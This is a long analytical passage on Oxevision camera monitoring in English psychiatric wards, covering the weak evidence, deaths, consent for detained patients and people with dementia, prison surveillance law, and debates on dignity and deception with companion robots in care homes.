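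relative change = (after ÷ before, Oxevision wards) ÷ (after ÷ before, control wards)

Self-harm fell by 22% on the monitored wards, to 0.78 times its earlier level. The 44% reduction is relative to the control wards, where self-harm must have risen to about 1.39 times its earlier level (0.78 / 1.39 ≈ 0.56). Nobody has explained why it rose by nearly 40% there.

The calculation is legitimate, because if self-harm was rising throughout the hospital, the Oxevision wards did better than the 22% figure suggests. But two control wards are too few to distinguish a general rise from the arrival of a few very unwell patients. At the rate the cost models assume, a 16-bed ward 90% full has about 49 such incidents a year, and one patient who self-harms repeatedly could account for a large share of them. Chua and colleagues argued in a published criticism that the 44% figure exaggerates the benefit,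 and Christodoulou told the Lampard Inquiry that the criticism was fair.

#### Savings on paper

Malcolm and colleagues used the 44% figure in their economic case for Oxevision. They estimated that on acute wards the system would cost £242 per patient and save £514, a net gain of £272. Of the £514, £101 came from less self-harm, £44 from quicker night checks and £369 from fewer hours of one-to-one observation, in which a staff member stays with a single patient. They assumed that these hours would fall by 20%, but the margin of error ran from a 36% fall to a 13% rise. If the hours did not change, the system would save £145 per patient, £97 less than it cost.

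Griffiths and colleagues also noticed a tension in the case for the system. Its supporters say it adds to ordinary care and does not replace contact with staff, yet they expect it to save money. In this model, most of the savings come from staff spending less time with patients.

### Who did the research

Griffiths and colleagues searched for studies published up to September 2024 and found 32 on surveillance in psychiatric wards, including ordinary CCTV, cameras worn by staff and location trackers. They rated half of the studies as low quality, and 28.1% declared a conflict of interest. Effects on self-harm, violence, quality of care and cost were weak or inconsistent, and the reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence that surveillance was achieving its aims.

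Nine of the 32 studies were about camera systems that measure vital signs, and all nine used Oxevision. Besides the work already mentioned, they include a second cost model by Malcolm and colleagues, a larger one by Buckley and colleagues, a survey by the company, and interviews by Dewa and colleagues at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital. Eight of the nine had conflicts of interest, and the reviewers rated the same eight as low quality.

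| Study | Subject | Manufacturer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Barrera, 2020 | Night checks from the office, one men's ward | Employed authors |
| Clark, 2021 | Vital signs in one seclusion room | Funded the project, employed authors |
| Malcolm, 2022 (two studies) | Cost models | Funded both |
| Ndebele, 2022 | Assaults on one men's intensive care ward | Employed two authors, helped with data |
| Oxehealth, 2022 | Survey of just over 75 patients | Wrote the report |
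| Ndebele, 2023 | Self-harm on four wards | Employed authors, paid for authors' time or expenses |
| Dewa, 2023 | Interviews with 12 patients and 12 staff | None declared |
| Buckley, 2024 | Cost model, five trusts | Funded it |

Tarassenko told Democracy for Sale that independent clinicians wrote the papers and kept editorial control, and that company employees co-authored some of them because they had contributed. Companies help to test their own products in much of medicine, as Donnelly told the inquiry, but she also listed the safeguards that drug trials use, such as publishing the analysis plan in advance and hiding from the analyst which group had the treatment. A company-funded study with those safeguards can be very good. The Oxevision studies are weak mainly because they are small and lack random assignment, and the manufacturer's involvement makes it harder to trust their results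 despite those weaknesses.

The review by Griffiths and colleagues excluded wards that treat only dementia, so it left out the falls study, which is some of the more promising evidence for Oxevision. The system is also well suited to the problem of falls, because a confused patient who gets out of bed at night usually isn't trying to hide it, whereas a patient who intends to harm herself may learn where the camera can see and how long an alert takes.

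#### Newer evidence

In June 2026, Donnelly and Christodoulou reported to the Lampard Inquiry that the research gives "only limited and cautious support" to Oxevision on psychiatric wards. They accepted that the technology is feasible, but found no strong independent evidence that it makes patients safer or is worth its cost. There has been no randomised trial. Donnelly thought one was possible, and Buckley and colleagues had recommended one that would randomly assign wards to the system. The researchers would first have to decide whether camera checks would replace in-person visits, because a trial of cameras used alongside visits would not show whether cameras can safely replace them.

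The largest recent study is a 2026 meta-analysis by Kekic and colleagues, which combined incident reports from six trusts on self-harm, falls, assaults, restraint and forced sedation. It extends a 2023 paper that the journal retracted. Some of the 2023 paper's authors worked for Oxehealth and listed it as their affiliation, but did not mention it in the conflicts of interest section. The peer reviewers could not see names or affiliations, so they did not know about the link. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors. The retraction was over disclosure, so it does not by itself show that the data were wrong.

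Combining six trusts makes chance a less likely explanation, but a before-and-after comparison still can't separate the cameras' effect from that of other changes made at the same time. If hospitals tend to install cameras while making other safety improvements, the comparison would probably overstate the cameras' benefit, and adding more hospitals would not correct this. According to a critique listed in *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), published by the campaign group Stop Oxevision, the analysis found no statistically significant association with four of the five measures. This does not prove that Oxevision has no effect on them, but it is weak evidence for a product that so many hospitals have already bought.

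Trusts have also run their own evaluations, with mixed results. Oxford Health's was generally positive, but the trust had lost the use of some clinical computer systems and could not report outcomes properly. In July 2025, a review at North East London raised significant safety concerns and found insufficient evidence that the system achieved its purpose. Staff at North Staffordshire were very positive, and the trust continued its pilot while it sought patients' views.

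### Deaths on monitored wards

In July 2022, Morgan-Rose Hart, who had just turned 18, was a detained patient at the Derwent Centre in Harlow, Essex. According to a summary of the coroner's prevention of future deaths report by Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, Oxevision alerted staff on her ward when a patient had been in the bathroom for more than three minutes, and staff then had to check on the patient in person. On 6 July, staff reset the alert, and Hart was unobserved for about 50 minutes before they found her unresponsive on the bathroom floor. She died six days later.

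Staff had entered incorrect and falsified observations of Hart for consecutive hours, as CCTV footage later helped to show. Senior nurses had signed off observation sheets that recorded no therapeutic contact. The coroner was concerned that some staff might have let the camera replace in-person checks, when it was only meant to supplement them. It was also unclear how the trust would make sure that staff answered bathroom alerts in future. The jury found that Hart died by misadventure and that neglect contributed.

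Other deaths share features with Hart's. Elise Sebastian, aged 16, died in April 2021 after staff found her unresponsive in her bedroom at a unit in Colchester. She should have had one-to-one care, but her inquest heard that the alert for her room was muted and that she was alone for 28 minutes, according to a BBC report excerpted by Patient Safety Learning (2025). Michael Nolan, aged 63, died at Basildon hospital two days before Hart. His inquest heard that staff had used Oxevision instead of physical checks, and the jury found their training in the system inadequate, according to Democracy for Sale.

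The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, described a death in a safety room at St Charles hospital in London in March 2023. Staff had relied on Oxevision to monitor the patient, but the system was switched off. The trust dismissed three people and said it had never intended technology to replace staff responsibilities.

Camera monitoring may also distress patients. Sophie Alderman, who was 27 and had a history of serious mental illness and self-harm, died at Rochford hospital in August 2022. In the months before, she had complained about the camera in her room, which she believed the government had hacked. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told the inquiry that the monitoring was unsafe and had contributed to her daughter's paranoia. One case cannot establish that a camera made an illness worse. But fear of being watched is a common symptom of psychosis, and hospitals should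 expect a camera over the bed to distress a patient who has that fear.

#### Did the device fail, or the ward?

In the deaths of Hart and Sebastian, the reported failures were in how staff responded to the alerts. These accounts contain no evidence that the software misread a pulse or missed a patient who was in view. At St Charles, staff relied on a system that was not running. Some nurses in hospitals without cameras also skip checks and falsify records, so removing Oxevision would not have guaranteed that anyone went to Hart's bathroom door.

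Tarassenko told Democracy for Sale that there was no evidence that "the appropriate use" of the technology had contributed to any inpatient's death. That may be true, but "appropriate use" excludes the uses that worried the coroner and the juries. Hospitals buy the system for busy wards that are often short of staff. If people on such wards predictably mute alerts or skip visits because they trust the camera, a fair assessment of its safety has to include those habits. Supervision in general raises the questions of why staff come to trust a silent monitor and how many false alarms it takes before they stop responding.

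In June 2021, a safety assessment at the North East London trust listed the risk that a user would not act when a patient's location or activity signalled danger. The assessors judged this risk acceptable and recommended going ahead. Just over a year later, Hart died at a different trust after staff failed to act on an alert about her location.

If staff can clear a bathroom alert from a screen, they can easily silence it without checking on the patient. An alert that stayed active until someone confirmed at the bedroom door that they had seen the patient would be harder to ignore, but also more tiresome when nothing was wrong. Distinguishing device failure from ward failure helps identify what to fix, but in a case like Hart's, both the device and the ward's practice may well need fixing.

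The figures each side gave the inquiry don't show whether Oxevision prevents more deaths than it causes. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* reports that, according to lawyers at the inquiry, five patients whom the system was monitoring in Essex died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. It notes that this does not show that the system caused the deaths. Cozens told the inquiry that the technology had helped staff respond to 1,774 incidents that could have led to serious harm. Weighing these figures would require comparing deaths among monitored patients with deaths among similar patients on wards without cameras, and estimating how often staff would have noticed the incidents anyway, on their next round or because they heard a fall.

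### Which hospitals still use it

About half of England's mental health trusts have used Oxevision, according to data presented to the inquiry in 2026. The trusts that supplied evidence for comparison with Essex have gone in different directions, as the Lampard Inquiry set out in July:

| Trust | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Oxford Health | In 25 of its 26 mental health wards, counting one due in June |
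| East London | In seclusion areas only, across 13 wards |
| North East London | Ended on most wards, kept in seclusion rooms and in suites where police bring people for assessment |
| South London and Maudsley | No longer used |

South London and Maudsley stopped using the system because one of the rooms closed, a patient's placement ended, and the trust moved its seclusion facility to a suite without the equipment. It reported no problems with the system. North East London's 2025 review recommended ending all use, with a gradual withdrawal from seclusion, but managers decided in January 2026 that they still needed a way to check vital signs there. Their decision fits the evidence reasonably well, because staff have few good ways to measure a patient's breathing in seclusion, while in an ordinary bedroom they can usually open the door.

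Essex Partnership, the trust responsible for Hart, Nolan and Alderman, still has Oxevision. Its chief executive, Paul Scott, said that remote monitoring was there to "complement therapeutic care and observations". In March 2026 an ombudsman ordered the trust to compensate a patient for failings in its use of the system. Stop Oxevision, citing documents released by the inquiry, reported that the trust then considered pausing the system but decided instead to leave it off in each room unless the patient agrees to it. This should help people like Alderman if staff explain the choice properly, but it doesn't address muted alerts in the rooms of patients who agree.

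The company told Novara Media that patient safety was its absolute priority and that it worked with hospitals on rigorous standards of compliance (*‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, 2026). Cozens had earlier accepted that the platform "may not be suitable for everyone". Bereaved families want more than a choice for each patient, and on 20 October 2026 their lawyers asked the inquiry to recommend suspending the system in psychiatric wards across England.

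The inquiry's chair, Kate Lampard, had received a similar request in December 2025 and wanted more evidence before deciding. *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech*, an article by NSUN, a network of people with experience of mental distress, described the October hearings as the last on this subject before she considers interim recommendations. A national suspension would have to deal with seclusion separately, because if the cameras there were suddenly switched off, staff would need another way to check that a sedated patient was still breathing.

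## What counts as consent from someone who cannot leave?

Essex Partnership now leaves Oxevision off unless a patient agrees to it, so this safeguard depends on whether the patient's consent is valid. Valid consent has four elements. The person needs enough information about what will happen. They need decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information for a particular decision and to communicate a choice. They must decide voluntarily, without pressure from people who have power over them, and they must have a way to withdraw. Any of these elements can fail in a place the person cannot leave, but in different ways for a detained psychiatric patient, a care home resident with dementia and a prisoner.

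### Where consent breaks down

Information should be the easiest element of consent to get right. In August 2026 the NHS trust for Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber (RDaSH) approved new rules for its cameras, the *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy*. Staff must explain what the system monitors, what data it captures and how long the trust keeps the data. But the sample script for nurses describes the images as brief and blurred, although staff can also see clear video. The list of things to explain also omits the fact that the system raises no alarm if a patient stops breathing. A patient who agrees because she expects such an alarm has misunderstood what she is agreeing to.

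A resident with dementia may follow an explanation in the morning and forget it by lunch. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, she can still make a valid decision if she retains the information long enough to choose. But she then won't remember agreeing to a companion robot when it arrives each afternoon. Prisons withhold some information on purpose, such as which words the call-monitoring software flags, because a prisoner who knew the words could avoid them.

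Detention does not show that a patient lacks capacity. The Act presumes that she has it until someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise choice is not proof that she lacks it. Capacity also depends on the decision. A resident may be able to decide whether she wants a robot beside her this afternoon, but not whether its manufacturer may keep a profile of her worries. Most prisoners have the capacity for decisions like these, so if their consent is doubtful, it is for a reason other than incapacity.

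The main difficulty with consent from someone who cannot leave is usually whether it is voluntary. The clinicians who offer a detained patient a camera also decide when she may go out and when she can go home. Officers' reports can affect a prisoner's privileges, and if every telephone line is monitored, he can avoid monitoring only by not calling his children. A useful test is what happens to someone who refuses. Suppose a patient accepts a camera because nurses would otherwise open her door every hour. If those checks are the ordinary care on her ward, the camera gives her an extra option, even if she dislikes both. If staff add checks or cancel her leave because she refused, they are coercing her.

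A consent form cannot show whether a patient agreed freely. The North East London trust's written procedure required patients to opt in, except in seclusion and similar areas. But the Lampard Inquiry reported that the trust's own 2025 review found little evidence that consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion.

Miss B, the Essex patient in the ombudsman's decision, could not withdraw from monitoring. According to Novara Media, the trust did not seek her consent, gave her too little information and did not turn the camera off when she asked. The ombudsman found that the monitoring had "exacerbated her feelings of anxiety, vulnerability and fear", and told the trust to pay her £925. A resident with dementia might withdraw consent by turning her chair away from a robot, but this helps her only if somebody notices. A prisoner can end a monitored call but cannot switch off the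 monitoring.

Rachel Harger, a solicitor who represents Stop Oxevision, told Novara Media that "consent is not a cure-all", because patients can only give meaningful consent to something that has a clinical justification. Without a good reason to film people in their bedrooms all day, asking for their consent is a formality. This may go slightly too far, since people who join medical trials validly consent to treatments of uncertain benefit. But their consent is valid because researchers have told them about the uncertainty. A ward that offers Oxevision should therefore tell patients how weak the evidence for it is.

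### NHS England's order of decisions

In February 2025 the body that oversees the health service in England published eight principles for technology on psychiatric wards. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* covers all NHS-funded mental health wards, including those for children and secure units, but not ordinary care homes or prisons. It sets out who should decide:

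1. If the patient has capacity, staff seek her consent and review the use of the technology with her regularly. For children under 16, to whom the Mental Capacity Act does not apply, staff consider whether the child is competent to decide.
2. If she lacks capacity and the technology is still the most appropriate, effective and proportionate option, staff seek consent from someone with legal authority. This can be a person with parental responsibility, an attorney whom the patient appointed in advance, or a deputy whom a court appointed.
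3. If nobody has that authority, staff make a best-interests decision with her family, carers or an advocate, and record how they reached it.
4. If her condition changes, staff assess her capacity again. Once she has regained it, they must ask her whether the monitoring may continue.

Many families would be surprised to learn that, in England, a husband or daughter cannot consent on behalf of an adult merely because they are the next of kin. Unless they are an attorney or deputy, they contribute to the best-interests decision but do not make it alone.

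A best-interests decision must take account of the patient's own wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. If a patient, like Sophie Alderman, believes that the government has hacked her camera, a clinician might reasonably doubt whether she can weigh the facts about it. But even if she cannot, her fear counts against using the camera, because being frightened in bed every night is bad for her whether or not the belief is true.

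After a best-interests decision, South London and Maudsley used Oxevision to check the vital signs of a woman it cared for apart from other patients, and to reduce the risk to staff. Protecting staff is a legitimate aim, but it is not automatically in the patient's interests, so a record of the decision should address staff safety and the patient's interests separately.

#### Whole wards and empty shifts

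Each of these decisions concerns one person, so a hospital cannot make them for a whole ward at once. NHS England rules out a "blanket approach" and warns that it could be unlawful. Some trusts nevertheless set a default for their seclusion rooms. North East London keeps the system on at all times in these rooms. East London has no standard process for seeking consent in seclusion, and a patient who objects can opt out only if the clinicians agree. Oxford Health dispenses with consent in seclusion only if the patient lacks capacity, the clinical team agrees, and the patient either refuses physical checks or poses a significant risk to others.

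East London says that patients in seclusion are often too unwell and distressed to discuss consent, and that asking could delay monitoring or upset them further. That is a good reason to start monitoring many of them quickly, but a weaker reason to have no consent process, because some secluded patients can answer and staff could ask others beforehand. A nurse could ask a patient on a calm day whether she would prefer a camera or staff checking through the window if she were secluded, and record her answer.

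NHS England also states that technology should never be a "solution" to low staffing that reduces the need for staff to spend time with patients. Hospitals may use it to free staff from other tasks, but should check that it saves time and that staff spend that time with patients. Some hospitals have justified buying the technology in ways that are hard to reconcile with this. According to Williamson, Oxford Health's own report stated that the trust had approved the business case because of "potential savings from reducing staffing". The trust replied that the system had not replaced any care or saved any money, and that staff used it only with explicit informed consent. Its evidence to the Lampard Inquiry was less absolute about consent, because the trust's clinicians can override the wishes of patients who lack capacity.

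### How an inspector and a trust apply this

Inspectors work from the Care Quality Commission (CQC) guide *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, last updated in August 2025. They check for an individual care plan or risk assessment, trained staff, and proof that patients still get the in-person care they need. Hospitals must tell patients and staff about the cameras, for example with signs that name a contact person, and must not use them for covert surveillance.

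For patients detained under the Mental Health Act, the CQC says hospitals should follow the principles of the Act's code of practice and consider the patients' views. For everyone else, they should consider consent or a best-interests assessment. Considering a patient's views is a weaker requirement than getting their agreement, and NHS England makes no such exception for detained patients who have capacity. A hospital could therefore satisfy a CQC inspector without meeting NHS England's national principles.

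The principles require staff to seek consent and to explain how a patient can withdraw it, but do not plainly state that a refusal by a patient with capacity is final. The 2026 policy of the trust for Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber mostly fills this gap. Staff must not use the system if a patient refuses, unless they have concerns about her capacity, and the same rules on capacity apply whether or not she is detained. If staff start or stop monitoring, senior clinicians review the decision within 24 hours and then weekly.

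This differs considerably from the trust's earlier policy, which said objections were to be noted on the patient's record "but NOT to be actioned at this stage", according to an open letter by Stop Oxevision. The group also complained that the old policy did not address whether to tell patients when staff had seen them undressed. Staff must now agree with each patient in advance how to handle such moments, including whether she wants to be told afterwards.

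Two weaknesses remain. Staff may doubt a patient's capacity only because she refused, yet not question the capacity of a confused patient who agrees. A ward could check for this by comparing how often staff assess capacity after a patient agrees and after one refuses. The policy also tells staff to activate a monitoring tablet whenever a patient enters seclusion and not to pause the system there. It does not explain how this fits with its rule that explicit consent comes first.

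### Do the principles oblige anyone?

The National Survivor User Network called the principles "vague and disappointing". It objected that trusts are not obliged to follow them and face no consequences if they don't. It also argued that the principles leave patients to enforce the law by bringing challenges. Its other criticism was that the principles recommend involving patients in every decision but don't show that patients helped to write them. It wanted NHS England to stop the use of all for-profit surveillance technologies and to write enforceable rules with patients.

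NHS England does not appear to have replied directly. On the last point, *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, an article for doctors, states that NHS England developed the guidance alongside people with lived experience, clinicians and others. The principles mention a conference and a project on camera systems that shaped them, but not which patients took part or what those patients changed.

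NSUN is right that the document creates no new duties, but much of what it describes is already law. Hospitals must comply with the Human Rights Act and data protection law whatever NHS England publishes, and the CQC's inspectors can apply a regulation on the need for consent. There has also been some enforcement. Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) describes evidence from October 2026 that NHS England wrote to trusts in 2023, later followed up and referred ten of them to the CQC. The referrals followed a review by the campaign itself. Stop Oxevision has since published a mock invoice to NHS England for 40 months of work, which supports NSUN's complaint about who carries the burden.

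The principles have probably had the most effect where a trust was already willing to change. The policy in Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber cites them as the basis for its consent rules. In Essex, according to Stop Oxevision, a 2025 review found only "limited assurance" about consent. The trust began asking patients first only after the ombudsman ruled in Miss B's favour.

### Assent from people with dementia

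Someone who lacks the capacity to give legally valid consent can still show whether she wants something. Her agreement, in words or behaviour, is called assent, and her refusal is called dissent. Hung, Zhao and colleagues explain how to look for both in *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (2025), which draws on two studies in Canadian care homes. Ten people with dementia took part in the study of Paro, a robotic seal, and 36 residents took part in the study of Lovot, a wheeled robot that recognises faces, follows people and responds to hugs.

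Hung and colleagues contrast two approaches to consent. Research ethics boards usually want a signature before a study begins, which protects people but treats consent as a single event. Under the second approach, everyday relational ethics, consent is part of a continuing relationship, so staff and researchers keep checking whether the person wants to carry on and adapt the session to them.

One example is Mr Lee, a resident with advanced dementia who could not sign a form and had no relatives or close contacts to decide for him. A care aide recommended that he take part because she had noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when other residents were with the robot, and remembered that he liked touching things. During the sessions, she and the researcher watched whether he reached out or laughed, or turned away.

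The case shows why excluding everyone who cannot sign is also harmful. Another resident, Mrs Zhang, spoke Mandarin and watched the Paro sessions from a distance because staff invited only people who spoke English. When a researcher finally asked her, she hugged the robot and talked about her white cat. Although no one had overridden a refusal, she had been harmed by not being given the chance to agree.

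Assent does not replace legal authority. Hung and colleagues state that guardians or next of kin gave written consent for participants, but one man had neither family nor close contacts, and it is unclear who authorised his participation. Under English law, if no relative or friend can advise on what a person would have wanted, researchers must find someone unconnected with the project to do so. For everyday use of a robot in a care home, a best-interests decision can settle whether to offer it, and the resident's assent then determines whether each session goes ahead.

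The researchers acknowledge that people can misread these signals. A smile may be politeness, and a resident who sits still may be absorbed or afraid. Mistaking fear for interest is the more serious error, because the resident has to endure something she cannot explain or escape. If the carer mistakes hesitation for refusal, the resident only misses 20 minutes with a robot and can try again tomorrow. A carer who is unsure should therefore stop, and ask a colleague who knows the resident better before the next session.

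Relying on assent requires somebody to watch for it. One project's researchers left a Paro at a home after the project ended and later found that staff had been leaving it with residents unsupervised. The researchers saw no safety problem, but nobody was there to notice if a resident wanted it gone. Assent works even less well for a bedroom sensor, because a sleeping resident gives no sign and even a waking one can't reach for a box on the wall or push it away. Staff would have to look for indirect evidence, such as a resident covering the sensor or starting to sleep badly after it was installed.

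### A robot with a camera in a shared lounge

Each decision so far has concerned one person, but consent is harder to settle in a communal room. Imagine an English care home where the manager wants to put a talking robot with a camera in a lounge shared by 20 residents. Sixteen agree, three lack the capacity to decide, and one, who has capacity, objects.

Individual decisions can settle who uses the robot. The sixteen can talk to it and the objector can ignore it. If any of the three has an attorney or deputy, that person decides for them. Otherwise, staff make a separate best-interests decision for each resident. The other residents' enjoyment does not count in these decisions, so it cannot justify using the robot with someone who finds it frightening.

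Individual consent cannot settle whether a robot's camera runs, because the camera films whoever is in front of it. The robot could try to recognise someone who objects to being filmed and delete her image, but it would first have to store her face and look for it, which is worse for her.

The manager can reasonably let residents vote on which afternoon the robot comes, but a vote of sixteen to one is a poor reason to film a woman in her own home. She also should not have a veto over everything that happens in a room she shares with 19 others. The manager should find an arrangement that causes her little inconvenience, such as sessions in another room or at fixed times, with the camera off or covered whenever the robot can work without it. If there is only one common room, staff should offer her somewhere pleasant to go and some company, rather than send her to her bedroom, which would punish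 her for objecting.

Data protection law supports the same conclusion. Hospitals and care homes need a legal basis for handling personal data, which is separate from a person's agreement to the machine. The trust for Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber asks patients to consent to monitoring but processes the data under its public duties and its role as a health provider. If a patient withdraws consent, monitoring stops, but existing recordings stay in her record. A private home would probably rely on its legitimate interests, because consent would not work as a basis for filming a group when any member could withdraw it at any moment. A resident can then object to the processing, and the home has to stop unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests, which entertainment is unlikely to provide.

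| Question | Who can settle it |
|---|---|
| Does this resident spend time with the robot? | The resident, or whoever lawfully decides for her, and then her assent each time |
| May the robot keep a profile of her? | The same people, as a separate decision |
| When is the lounge free of the robot? | The residents together, including the objector |
| Does the camera run, and does anyone store the images? | The home, after it has assessed the risks and consulted residents and families |
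| Can anyone outside the home see through the camera? | The home, in its contract with the supplier |

#### Visitors, staff and remote operators

Visitors use the lounge too. It makes little sense to ask a grandson who comes for half an hour to sign a form, and making consent a condition of entry would force him to accept the camera to see his grandmother. The home should put a clear sign at the door, tell regular visitors in advance and have a camera-free place for visitors to sit. The cameras in Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber are in bedrooms, but the trust still requires signs in public areas and early notice to families and visitors.

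Staff can leave at the end of a shift, but many need the job too much to refuse their employer, so their consent is also a weak basis for filming them. A home should consult them before it buys the robot, and state whether managers may use the footage in disciplinary cases. Without a stated rule, carers may reasonably assume that managers will use it, and so avoid the robot.

Remote operators are easy to forget because nobody in the room can see them. A resident who agrees to a robot has not agreed to a technician watching her through its camera. Stop Oxevision's open letter reported that the manufacturer's staff could view some clear video clips to check how the equipment was working. It also described a rival product, Care Protect, which records video and sound and has people monitoring it remotely. A home should tell residents who can look in, from where and for what purpose. The robot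 should show by a light or sound when someone is connected, and the home should log each connection. An operator should ask before entering a bedroom, as a carer would knock, and wait for an answer.

### Why prisons seldom rely on consent

Oxevision's manufacturer first marketed it for police cells, prisons and other places of detention, according to Novara Media. Hospitals are now expected to ask patients before they switch it on. A prison would instead rely on the governor's statutory powers, partly because a prisoner is not free to refuse and because a security measure is of little use if the person it is meant to control can switch it off. UK data protection law also treats consent as doubtful where there is a clear imbalance of power between a person and a public authority.

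Prisoners do not lose their right to privacy altogether. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life even in a cell, and the authorities have to justify any interference with it. Three requirements take the place of consent:

- **Legality.** A clear and accessible law must permit the measure and limit how officials use it. In *Gorlov and Others v. Russia* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found that permanent camera surveillance in cells violated Article 8 because Russian law did not define the power clearly enough.
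- **Necessity.** The measure must serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing a death or a crime, and a less intrusive one must not be enough. In *Daly* (2001), the House of Lords rejected a policy that required all prisoners to leave their cells while officers examined their legal letters. Officers could have removed only those who tried to intimidate them or disrupt the search.
- **Proportionality.** The benefit must be worth the intrusion for the people affected, even if nothing milder would work.

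Under the Prison Rules for England and Wales, a governor may place a prisoner under constant camera observation in his cell if this is necessary for somebody's health or safety, to deal with crime or to keep security and good order, and if it is proportionate to that aim. A governor could probably justify a camera for a few days, with regular reviews, for a man who tried to kill himself yesterday. It would be much harder to justify cameras in every cell on the wing in case one of the other men does the same. The same reasoning applies in *Daly*, which concerns prisoners' letters, and in NHS England's rule against blanket use in patients' bedrooms.

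Consent still has a place in prison health care, because a prisoner with capacity can refuse medical treatment. A nurse who offers him a wristband that tracks his heart condition needs his agreement, and he should be able to take it off without losing anything except the monitoring. If officers also want the data to find out whether he was awake during a disturbance, the agreement he gave the nurse does not cover that. The prison would have to show that this second use is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

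## Does a robot carer or companion harm a person's dignity?

A resident can enjoy a companion robot while her family thinks it degrades her. In Hung and colleagues' Canadian study of Paro, a robotic seal, a mother was delighted to join a group session, but her son found it "embarrassing" and "childish". He was worried about her dignity, not that anyone had forced her to take part, and after a family conversation he came to respect her wish to join. People use the word "dignity" in several senses, and a robot can protect it in one sense while damaging it in another.

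### What dignity means

Some critics would drop the word "dignity". The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that in medicine it means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy. The psychologist Steven Pinker called dignity "a squishy, subjective notion". They have a point, since campaigners for and against assisted dying both appeal to it. *Dignity, Robots and Care for the Elderly*, a web page from the European research project SHERPA, describes emotional appeal as one use of the word in debates about care robots.

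Amanda Sharkey's *Robots and Human Dignity* (2014) clears up much of the confusion by separating different senses of "dignity". She draws on the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt, who distinguished four kinds. One, which he called *Menschenwürde*, the German word for human dignity, is a worth that all people have and cannot lose, whatever they do or whatever happens to them. It underlies human rights. A robot cannot reduce this worth, but this worth creates duties. Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen, in *Demands of dignity in robotic care*, divide these into negative and positive duties. For example, a care home must not humiliate a resident, and it must make sure that somebody helps her to the toilet.

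A person can have more or less of Nordenfelt's other three kinds of dignity. Dignity of merit comes from rank or achievement, and dignity of moral stature from acting honourably. Dignity of identity, the most relevant to care, is the self-respect people have as independent persons with a history, a future and relationships. Illness, old age and other people can damage it, and a machine that hoists a woman out of bed without asking her probably would too. The philosopher Doris Schroeder adds comportment dignity, a dignified bearing in the eyes of others. The son at the Paro session seems to have been worried about this kind.

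Dignity can also mean being able to live by one's own choices. Here Sharkey uses philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which lists ten things that people must be able to do or be, at least up to a threshold, to live a life worthy of human dignity. They include being healthy, moving about freely, forming attachments, living with and towards others, playing, and having some control over one's surroundings. On this view, people need a real opportunity to do these things, even if they choose not to. A care home resident who skips the singalong because she hates singing is better off than one who misses it because nobody offered to wheel her there.

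These last two senses can give different verdicts on the same machine:

| Machine | Standing that treatment can injure | Ability to live by one's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that lifts a resident from bed to wheelchair | Harm if it carries her like a baby or an object, gain if she gives the command | Gain, because she can reach other people and events |
| Robot that stops a man with dementia from going out | Harm if he feels trapped or humiliated | Loss of free movement, but perhaps more years in his own home |
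| Robotic seal | Harm if others see her as childish | Gain in play, attachment and conversation |

Somebody then has to decide which verdict matters more. Nussbaum at first resisted such trade-offs because she thought everyone was entitled to reach the threshold for all ten capabilities. She later accepted that in a tragic choice some capabilities may come first, if they open up others or if losing them does damage throughout a person's life. For example, being able to get out of bed makes other capabilities possible, while constant humiliation can harm every part of a person's life.

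Sharkey also points out gaps in the list. It omits privacy, which almost every report on dignity in care mentions, and includes little about how humiliation feels. It also does not distinguish real from simulated company, because Nussbaum was not writing about machines that replace people. The capability account therefore cannot settle the oldest objection to companion robots, that their company is false.

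### The argument from deception

The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged care consultant Linda Sparrow made this objection early and forcefully. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, called it unethical to substitute "robot simulacra for genuine social interaction". Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A robot cannot care about a resident or be pleased to see her.
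2. It works as a companion only if she believes, at some level, that it does care.
3. Her belief is false, and people want to be cared for, which is more than feeling as if they were.
4. Anyone who gives her the robot for company is therefore encouraging a delusion, and making her happier does not justify that.

Critics mostly attack the second step. The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper hold that a robot's design is deceptive only if it misleads people into believing the robot is a real human or animal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) describe this as a high bar. By this standard, a resident who knows she is stroking a machine has not been deceived, even if she talks to it fondly, just as a widow can say goodnight to her husband's photograph while knowing he is dead.

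Staff who use these robots describe something similar. For *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots*, Ware, Rigaud and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 professionals from nursing homes and geriatric hospitals in and around Paris. Most believed that some patients recognise the robot as an object and willingly treat it as a living thing anyway. All agreed that staff should present the robot openly as a robot, but several thought that repeating the point would spoil the session, and one neuropsychologist said that constant reminders would be "incredibly tiresome".

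This reply is weaker for people with dementia, who may know one day that the seal is a machine and not know it the next. Some patients thought that Nao, a small humanoid robot, had hurt itself when it fell. Many believed it was acting by itself when a member of staff was controlling its speech and movements from a computer. Another paper on Lovot, the wheeled robot that responds to hugs, by Hung and colleagues is titled "It's always happy to see me". That could be a figure of speech or the false belief that the Sparrows had in mind.

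Another reply is that pretence is common in good dementia care. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, start from the observation that carers often need white lies or misdirection to provide necessary care. When a woman asks for the fifth time that morning where her late husband is, a kind carer may say that he is at work. If that is acceptable, it seems harsh to condemn a carer for not correcting a resident who thinks a robot seal is hungry.

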